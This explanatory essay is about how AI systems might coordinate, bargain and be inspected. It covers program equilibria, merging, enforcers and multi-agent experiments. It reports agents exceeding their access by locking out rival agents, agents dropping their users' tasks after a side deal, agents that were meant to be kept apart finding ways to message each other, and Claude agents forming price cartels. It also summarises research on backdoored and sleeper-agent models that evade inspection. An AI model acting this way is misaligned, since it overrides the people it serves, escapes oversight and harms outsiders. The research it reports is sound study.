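*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains a solution based on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove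 that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates. A defector cannot exploit FairBot, because a sound system contains no proof that a defector will cooperate. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing time.

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if both did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this problem by cooperating without simulating with some small probability, say one in ten. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about ten steps on average, when one simulated program cooperates without simulating and every program before it in the chain copies that choice.

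A state that always armed would sometimes catch this program cooperating, but it would average 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 80 = 83 units, which is much less than 100. With three states, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so new simulations start faster than old ones end. The paper solves this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers. The parties don't need to settle on one design, because *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that search for proofs can cooperate with programs that simulate.

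These results assume that the code decides what happens. State A would have to know that the program it read is the one controlling B's arms factories, and that B's generals cannot override it. Reading the code is also a problem if the decision-maker is a modern AI system, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers in a neural network, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

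In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by writing short programs that the other side could read and test. To check how well models understand such programs, the researchers showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when it could not see the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

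That would be too many mistakes for an arms treaty, but o4-mini is an old model, and the parties to a treaty could choose programs that are easy to check. The harder problem is that a short program binds the AI system that wrote it only if that system has no other way to act.

### Copies of the same system

AI companies run many copies of the same model at once. If all the copies have the same goals for the world, they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat each other. No large group of people has goals that are nearly so well aligned. But copies can also be given opposing instructions. If one negotiates for A and another for B, they could be as much at odds as two human negotiators, even though they are the same model.

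Such copies might still cooperate because they think alike. In the arms race, a copy can expect its twin to reach the same decision, so it seems to be choosing between 100 units each and 80 units each. But its choice does not cause the twin's, and whatever the twin does, arming gains it 10 more units. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that most of them discuss exact copies and treat merely similar agents only informally. Two copies with different instructions and experiences would be merely similar.

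Agents that agree completely can still coordinate badly. The staff of a charity may share a goal but do the same job twice because nobody knew what the others were doing. AI systems could also be harder to hold to a promise because they are easy to copy. A program that can move to another computer and take another name can hide from a court more easily than a person with a body can.

### Merging

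Two AI systems merge when they replace themselves with one that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they will miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a bigger company has more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own interests.

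Two AI systems might avoid that trouble too by building a third that tries to maximize a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new system while building it. Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

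Suppose one system wants forest and owns 100 plots of desert, while another wants solar power and owns 100 plots of wetland. A wetland plot can produce 1 unit of forest or 0.1 units of power, and a desert plot can produce 0.1 units of forest or 1 unit of power. On their own, the first system gets 10 units of forest and the second gets 10 units of power. Now they merge, and their successor maximizes

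0.5 × forest + 0.5 × power.

On a wetland plot, forest adds 0.5 to this sum and power adds only 0.05, so the successor plants trees there. It puts solar panels in the desert for the same reason. It produces 100 units each of forest and power, ten times what the two systems produced separately. They could have achieved the same result by swapping land, but each would have had to trust the other to go through with it.

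The outcome depends heavily on the weights. If forest had a weight of only 0.05, planting a wetland plot would add 0.05 to the sum, while covering it with panels would add 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The successor would therefore cover all 200 plots with panels, and the system that wanted forest would get nothing.

If both sides want the same thing, as A and B do, a weighted sum gives everything to whichever side has the larger weight, so no weights reliably produce a split of 9 trillion and 1 trillion. The parties could let a lottery choose the weights, with a 90 percent chance that A gets the larger one. On average, A would receive 9 trillion and B would receive 1 trillion, just as with the die. But A could no longer attack after losing, because its army would belong to the successor. Merging can enforce the outcome of the lottery, but the parties still have to agree on the odds.

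Merging in this form requires two goals that someone can write down and add together. Trained neural networks don't have goals written out this way. Developers adjust the numbers in a network until its behavior scores well, and nobody knows where in the network to find any goals it acquires, so another system can't copy them into a formula. Future systems might learn to isolate the parts of their networks that matter, or systems designed with separate, readable goals might outcompete the rest because they could merge. Both possibilities are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet.

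The handover is also difficult because neither side can easily tell whether the other has kept back money or a hidden copy of itself. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so, and he asked who could do this once only two groups were left.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai answered that machines able to merge would not need such laws. He also warned that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that does not. If merging is a large advantage, the systems that are safest for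 people could lose to systems that people cannot shut down or change.

### An enforcer that both sides have inspected

Rivals could also stay separate and appoint an AI system to enforce their agreement. They would inspect it together to confirm that it favored neither side, and give it the means to punish violations. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed much of what this would take in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He wants states that develop an AI system under a treaty to be able to verify that it will respect the terms and will not act for one member against the others. Where AI replaces soldiers and police, he wants opposing factions to audit its motives together and approve them by a large majority.

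In the dispute over the prize, the enforcer would not have to be stronger than A. It could hold 2 trillion dollars of A's assets as a deposit and give them to B if A seized B's 1 trillion. A would then lose by cheating, provided it could not also seize the deposit. An agreement about most of the world's resources would need a much more powerful enforcer, and nobody could overrule that enforcer if its motives turned out to be bad.

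States have inspected each other closely before. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). This worked without much trust, partly because missiles are too big to hide easily. Computers are harder to inspect. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never managed to agree on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

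Shulman compares checking an AI model for hidden triggers, called backdoors, to checking Windows for secret weaknesses. Russian or Chinese experts can search the code and stop using Windows if they find a weakness, but they cannot be sure of finding them all. An AI model with a backdoor could likewise behave perfectly for years and then change sides when somebody enters a code word.

Wiblin suggested that both sides could examine the training data and retrain the model themselves to confirm they got the same result. Shulman found this too optimistic, since people have planted weaknesses even in software whose code is public. In 2024, for example, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used on many Linux computers, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Shulman still wants as many records as possible, because each one is another place where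 a cheat might make a mistake.

The country that is ahead in AI may refuse to hand over its model anyway, since the model gives it a strong position in the negotiations. Shulman expects inspection to become fairly easy once the technology is mature, because every country will be able to train its own advisers. Inspection will be hardest early on, when people would have the most influence over a settlement.

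He suggests that the weaker side could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger side's AI, since checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as early evidence. Its researchers had GPT-4 write programs with backdoors and tested ways of getting correct programs without letting the backdoors through. The methods helped but were not perfect.

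Inspection could also make agreements easier without an enforcer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman imagined researchers reading the motives of a new model and finding that it planned to take over the world. Each government would know that the others faced the same evidence and probably wanted to avoid the same disaster, even though it could not read their minds. He added that governments might start racing again once they thought the risk had dropped to 1 percent.

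### How far inspection has come

Researchers test inspection methods by hiding something in a model and seeing whether anyone can find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

Samuel Marks and colleagues had more success in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is a problem for a treaty because a leading country would be reluctant to give inspectors the access that the successful teams had. The teams also had an easier job than treaty inspectors would, since nobody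 with the resources of a state had tried to fool them.

Outside testing also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal.

Inspectors can assess a model better if they can examine its internal workings, and Anthropic has used tools to do this when assessing its own models before release. A government inspecting a rival's model would have a harder task, because it would have to assume that someone had trained the model to pass the inspection.

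Formal verification offers more certainty about a narrower range of things. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets an exact specification. Such proofs could protect the ordinary software around an enforcer, but they do not show whether a large neural network favors one side, because nobody knows how to state "this model favors neither country" precisely enough to prove it.

A research program led by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, aims to produce proofs about software and small, single-purpose neural networks. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the program should have usable tools by the end of 2027. Dalrymple's original plan assumed that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, which he no longer expects.

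For now, the most trustworthy enforcer would be a very simple one, such as a short program with verified code that releases a deposit when agreed sensors detect a violation. Such a program could not determine whether a new laboratory was really a weapons factory, and a settlement over the world's resources would raise many questions like that.

### Dividing the gains

All of these mechanisms could enforce an unfair agreement as well as a fair one. In the dispute between A and B, both sides prefer peace to war if A gets between 8 and 10 trillion. War would waste 2 trillion, and one natural rule is to divide that saving equally. Each side then gets 1 trillion more than war would give it, so A ends up with 9 trillion and B with 1 trillion.

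Now suppose A builds a weapon that does not improve its chances of winning but raises B's cost of war from 1 trillion to 3 trillion. War is then worth −2 trillion to B, and peace saves 4 trillion. If they divide the savings equally, A gets 10 trillion and B gets nothing. A has gained a trillion just by becoming able to hurt B more. Most people would call this extortion, but nobody has found a generally accepted rule for distinguishing extortion from hard bargaining. B could adopt a policy of ignoring such threats, but if A did not believe B would stick to it, B might have to suffer the war.

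Better ways of making commitments can cause bargaining to fail. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 trillion. If A binds itself to accept no less than 9.5 trillion and B binds itself to accept no less than 1 trillion, they will fight, although both would have preferred a split of 9 and 1. Each side has a reason to commit first so that the other has to give way. More intelligent negotiators might foresee and avoid this, but intelligence alone does not determine who should get the larger share.

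### Coordination by degrees

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts that people need to plan for AI systems that act as one. Today's systems cannot merge, and he expects their ability to coordinate to grow gradually, with some getting better at it than others. He thinks people will probably hand over control while AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do. Power would concentrate gradually, so people could notice and pull back if the harm became too great. He also expects law and trade to survive, because war usually leaves even very powerful parties worse off than law and trade do.

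The obstacles to merging and inspection support Barnett's view that perfect coordination will not arrive all at once. But gradual improvement can have a sudden effect. In the arms race, a state gains 10 units by breaking a promise not to arm. If the penalty is 15 units, inspectors have to catch more than two thirds of violations to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch 60 percent, the expected penalty is 9 units and both states arm, but at 70 percent it is 10.5 and the agreement holds. AI systems making agreements with each other could cross such a threshold suddenly, and people might have little warning.

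They could also change a great deal without acting as a single group. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without inviting any African rulers. Thirty years later many of the same powers were at war with each other.

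## What AI agents do when they must cooperate

Researchers have tested how well AI agents with a shared goal work as a team, dividing up the work and keeping out of each other's way. They have also tested whether agents with conflicting goals can make agreements that each could profit from breaking. A settlement depends on such agreements, because its parties would want different things. The teamwork results are much more impressive, but they are weak evidence about whether rivals could rely on each other.

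### Large teams with one goal

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, while one researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They recovered once they used a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent could look up what to work on next.

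In November, 1,000 agents repeated the proof without that platform or a researcher directing them. One agent led, 999 helped, and they used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They finished in 28.7 hours. Their job was easier because they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. But nobody told them how to organize the work, except that one agent would lead and hand out tasks.

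Proofs suit big teams because the work splits into pieces and a computer can check each one. It is also fairly easy to tell whether a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, works. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote one that could build the Linux operating system. Writing it cost about $20,000.

Agents do worse when there is no such test. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and the games were consistently bad. Agents running older models kept editing the same files, then abandoned most of their changes because the changes conflicted. Agents running newer models mostly avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.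 Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Some of these failures happen because copies of a model are so alike. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the project the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all tried to be first. In the worst case, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Human groups share some of the other weaknesses. Anthropic gave each member of a four-agent group a few facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, and the right choice depended on facts that only one member knew. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people make the same mistake because they mostly discuss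 what everyone already knows.

Teams of AI agents will probably improve, since Epoch AI expects companies to train models to start and direct copies of themselves instead of assigning roles by hand. A team that can do the work of a department could speed up people's loss of influence.

### Agents that talk without being told to

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during tests found a way to leave each other messages, although nobody had told them to. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, studied when agents communicate unprompted. They gave five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions each. In the main comparison, an agent could see each function's outputs for eight inputs it tried, then had to predict the outputs for new inputs. Its score depended only on its own predictions.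 Some groups had no way to communicate. The other groups' instructions mentioned a message board, but did not mention other agents or suggest posting anything.

Four of the 13 models, including three of Anthropic's, never posted on the message board. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, Argon scored 0.63 without the board and 0.94 with it. In one run, Argon's agents asked each other early on to hold back their test inputs so that they could divide up the exploration. Astra's agents, given the same problem, first compared results after using most of their inputs.

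The researchers also varied how many functions the agents shared. Before reading any messages, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol posted about equally often whether or not they shared functions. After reading one, they posted 31.8 more messages per run on average if they shared all eight functions, and so had something to gain from talking, and 7.7 more if they shared none.

In a further test, the researchers removed the board and left a note in a shared folder from a fictitious agent asking for data. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run where they had only four or eight inputs per function. Some agents running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ignored the note because they thought it was irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

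This fits theories of how people learn from one another, though Eichhorn and colleagues did not run the task with human groups. The agents were copies of one model and lost nothing by sharing, so they had no reason to lie. The experiment therefore belongs with the results on teamwork. It does suggest that machine coordination could arise without people setting it up on purpose, because the strongest models may start communicating once they have a channel and a reason to use it.

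### Agreements that come with enforcement

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting agents to cooperate when their interests conflict. It used four games in which all players do well if they all cooperate, but each is tempted not to.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half before they split it evenly. A player who contributes a point gets only half of it back.
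- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it also takes 2 dollars from the other, so each wants to undercut.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate, but the second player can get 20 by keeping everything.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from 2024. When they played each game once, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected by keeping its point in about 80 percent of cases. The researchers had told every model to maximize its own points, so defecting was the correct way to follow instructions and doesn't indicate bad character.

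The researchers then added four mechanisms that reward cooperation. With repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players keep changing partners but can see what each partner did before. With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, using rules everyone knows in advance. With contracts, payments between players depend on what they do. The agents wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use.

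A contract for the prisoner's dilemma might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points, and the contract reduces the payoff from defecting from 3 to 1. Against a defector, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for the one who delegates if only one does. This is similar to the programs described earlier that read each other's code.

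The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. The figure is 0 percent if everyone defects and 100 percent if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
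| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points become more common. The figures rise because models that use the mechanisms badly die out, not because any agent learns. The result is still relevant, since people and companies would presumably stop using agents that negotiate badly.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players could sustain full cooperation under any of these mechanisms, although those that rely on repeated play need a high enough chance of further rounds. The differences between mechanisms therefore reflect how well the models used each one. The models used reputation especially badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

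People are warier of strangers too, at least when they have no records of the strangers' past behavior. In the human data that Gao and Raffo (2026) use in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, players cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but 29 percent when partners kept changing. Most of the five small, older models Gao and Raffo tested cooperated more than people did, whether or not their partners changed, which seems to reflect habit more than skill.

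The biggest limitation of CoopEval is that enforcement was guaranteed, because the software always made the payments once the players had accepted a contract. The results show that fairly ordinary models from 2025 can write and use good agreements when something else enforces them, but not that rivals could build an enforcer they both trusted.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

A 2025 paper that shares two authors with CoopEval reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to free-ride in public goods games. That would be worrying if it meant that smarter models cooperate less.

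Newer results do not support such a simple rule. In CoopEval, the newer models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games and found that the reasoning versions were no less cooperative on average. Larger models were somewhat more cooperative, but the largest had only 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

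AI agents still free-ride. In the public goods game, only 2.4 percent of the results Kumar and colleagues recorded came close to the best outcome for the group. People fall short too. In early rounds they usually contribute 40 to 60 percent of what they have, and they contribute less later.

Models did much better in a game where the players' interests hardly conflict. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all choose 10, each earns 10 points, but if one chooses 0, everyone who chose 10 loses 10 points. Human groups usually drift down to an effort of 3 or 4. The models came close to the best outcome 64 percent of the time, although many were small models. AI systems may therefore have an early advantage over people when the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will do.

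AI agents may also be more likely than people to change their behavior all at once. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) compared nine older open models with people playing a prisoner's dilemma against their neighbors in a large network. In one network, people cooperated 37 percent of the time, and agents running the model that matched them best did so 29 percent of the time. But individual cooperation rates varied more than twice as much among the people. Anthropic found that Claude agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment.

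### When somebody has to lose

Every player in CoopEval could gain from cooperating. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied a harder case, in which some members of a group may have to lose. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish per round. The fish they leave double in number, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, they can take 50 fish per round, more than the 35 they need. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56, so they can take only 28, exactly enough for four of them.

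The agents could write laws as short programs, try them out and adopt them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 75 percent of runs with laws, compared with 52.5 percent of runs without them. The difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple tests, so it could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the success rate was 2.5 percent with laws and zero without.

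The agents thought of removing a member but rarely agreed to it. Proposals whose preview named the member to be removed passed 1.6 percent of the time. When Rehm put one removal law to repeated votes, it passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the victim immediately, and 55 percent if the removal would come later. An agreement to a later removal might not last, since some agents that accepted it may object once they see who will be removed.

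A reserve of 100 units worked better, raising the success rate in the harshest version to 27.5 percent. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, all five agents survived because they had voted to share the reserve. This fits Fearon's point that compensation can often settle a dispute over something the parties cannot divide. Rehm used eight mostly small or mid-sized models, so stronger ones might manage the crisis better. Letting the same models reason at length also raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, but they succeeded by removing members.

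### Rivals without an enforcer

Anthropic also tested how copies of a model behave when their instructions conflict. Three copies had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each had enough access to lock the others out of the shared machine.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, although some of those truces came only after one agent had locked out its rivals and then relented.

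In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between their programming languages. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that it would probably win. The agents bargained over the rules, and the losers accepted the outcome although nothing forced them to. This was a small settlement among machines, but it led two of the three agents to drop what their users had asked for. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to step in.

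Agents can also make agreements at the expense of people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A cartel like this needs no outside enforcer, because every seller can see a price cut and respond by cutting its own price.

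### How close this brings machine coordination

AI systems already make small agreements with each other. The experiments do not show when an agreement as large as a settlement might be reached, but they suggest that negotiating skill will not be what delays it. Models from 2025 could draft workable contracts, and Mythos 5 could usually end a fight that older models could not. Agreements between powerful rivals probably depend more on the inspection and enforcement described earlier, which are much less advanced.

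Progress may also be uneven, because it depends on what companies train their agents to do. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents as obedient helpers could make them too willing to go along with other agents, while training them to compete could make them exploitative. Claude formed cartels and threatened its rivals in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and do well in business. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. A single release could therefore make AI systems noticeably better or worse at dealing with each other.

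None of these games had much at stake, and an agreement that holds for a few points may fail for a larger prize. In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can expect about five rounds, including the current one. Cooperating throughout earns 10 points. Against a partner who responds to betrayal by defecting in every later round, defecting earns 3 points now and 1 in each of the four later rounds, or 7 in total, so even a selfish player should cooperate. If the first betrayal earned 7 points instead of 3, the total would be 11 and the player should defect. A party that could seize most of the world's resources by cheating once would face no later rounds in which others could punish it.

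The players in CoopEval also could not attack the software that enforced their contracts or hide their actions. Real rivals could try both, and they could spend years earning trust before breaking it. An AI system that planned to cheat once the prize was big enough would have good reason to keep its word in all of these games.

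## AI tools that help people reach agreements

People could also use AI systems to reach agreements with one another. They give up on many deals that would benefit everyone, often because it takes too long to hear everybody out or costs too much to check who kept their word. AI could greatly reduce this time and expense while people still have enough influence to bargain with.

### Six designs

Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, published the most detailed plans in its series of articles *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Six of the designs are meant to help people coordinate.

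- **Facilitation.** A system interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, shows them where they disagree, and revises a proposal until they can live with it.
- **Negotiation.** A neutral mediator hears each side's private information, usually from AI delegates, and looks for deals that all sides would accept.
- **Arbitration.** An AI judge settles disputes over contracts.
- **Matchmaking.** A system introduces people who would gain from working together but have never met.
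- **Transparency of institutions.** A system compares what public bodies claim with what their internal records show.
- **Confidential monitoring.** An AI auditor confirms that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets.

Suppose a designer builds a website for 5,000 dollars and the client refuses to pay, claiming that it doesn't work. If a lawsuit costs 8,000 dollars, the designer won't sue, and the client knows it. With an AI arbitrator, the two would submit their contract before the work began and confirm that the system had interpreted the terms correctly. In a dispute, the system would collect their messages, files and payment records and interview them both. It would assess the case from each party's perspective, under legal precedent and by ordinary moral standards, and then explain its ruling. If the designer won and the client had paid a deposit, the money would go to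 the designer automatically. Either side could pay a small fee for another review or a larger one for human auditors, and could still go to court.

Current models can do a basic version of this. But Forethought acknowledges that the models' judgment may not be good enough when the stakes are high, and that it's unclear how to handle conflicting evidence about physical events. Nobody can yet verify that an AI judge is neutral, and courts would have to recognize its rulings.

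Confidential monitoring is closer to what a treaty needs. Suppose company A has promised company B not to train a model above a certain size. They hire an AI auditor together and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of A's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then writes a report in which it answers the questions, describes how complete its access was, and notes any signs that somebody tried to mislead it. Both companies get the report, and the auditor's operator then deletes A's data. B learns whether A kept its promise, but not how A trains its models.

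Forethought considers this harder to build than most of the other designs, because the really useful versions may have to be extremely reliable. B would need to know that the auditor's hardware was running the agreed program and leaking nothing to A or anyone else. AI also makes it easier for A to forge its records, so an ambitious version might send robots to inspect A's offices and interview the staff. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits. Even a very good auditor would be less dangerous than the enforcer described earlier, because it can only write a report.

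The transparency tools could help people keep the influence they have. Britain's Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, falsely showed that money was missing. Forethought thinks better oversight could have prevented this. Existing watchdogs could already use AI to read records faster, but continuous access to an institution's records would probably require new laws, which the institutions might resist.

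### Tools for cartels and coups

AI tools that help people reach agreements could also help criminals trust each other. Price-fixing cartels often fall apart because members secretly sell below the agreed price, and a confidential AI auditor could check everyone's sales and expose the cheats. People plotting a coup could use one to confirm that their partners had moved their troops. Forethought names both collusion and coups as dangers, and adds that people may have less reason to be decent to each other once automated checks replace trust.

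Forethought therefore favors speeding up "defense-favoured" coordination tools rather than all of them. These are designed to help society protect itself without giving much help to people who would abuse them. For example, a facilitation tool whose workings everyone can see is not very useful to conspirators. Small groups with clear interests can also already coordinate fairly easily, so easier coordination might help large groups most. Forethought expects somebody to build these tools anyway because they are so useful, and thinks that careful people who start early can influence which versions spread.

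That last argument is persuasive for facilitation but weaker for confidential monitoring. Both a settlement between rivals and a conspiracy would depend on monitoring more than on any of the other tools. The auditor could report crimes to the police, but then few governments would let it see their secrets. Forethought also expects businesses to adopt coordination tools faster than diplomats will, and wealthy users to benefit first because the tools may be expensive to run. Cartels might therefore have good auditors before treaty inspectors do. Forethought considers it an open question which versions would do more good than harm, and the answer also depends on how much they would help AI systems coordinate.

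### The Habermas Machine

Facilitation has the most experimental evidence so far. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, on more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

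The participants mostly worked in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to draft a new set.

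*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the system's success to this simulated election. Rankings also make exaggeration less effective, because someone who pretends to hate a statement can rank it last but can't make their ranking count for more than anyone else's.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They trained one member of each group to mediate and promised that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time, a modest margin over amateurs, but the machine took seconds rather than the several minutes people needed.

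The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. In one set of groups, everyone was on the same side of the question 22.8 percent of the time before the discussion and 38.6 percent afterward. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer, so mediation seems to matter. But the mediator may not have to be an AI, since opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

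The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

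Agreeing required little sacrifice in these experiments, because nobody had to pay more tax or give up a weapon afterward. The participants also had little reason to lie about their opinions, whereas a government negotiating over territory would have plenty. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes another objection, from Volpe, that a system built to maximize consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason for themselves. This is a serious problem for democratic debate, but it matters less for a treaty, where the parties can go on disagreeing about almost everything as long as they sign the same text.

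### What later trials added

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task like the one Anthropic gave to groups of AI agents, in which members have to pool what they know. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. It did not know who the best candidate was. With its help, 56.5 percent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

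Some of this improvement may come from members agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Groups in which each member had a private facilitator chose correctly more often than groups without any help, even though they did not reveal significantly more hidden facts about the best candidate.

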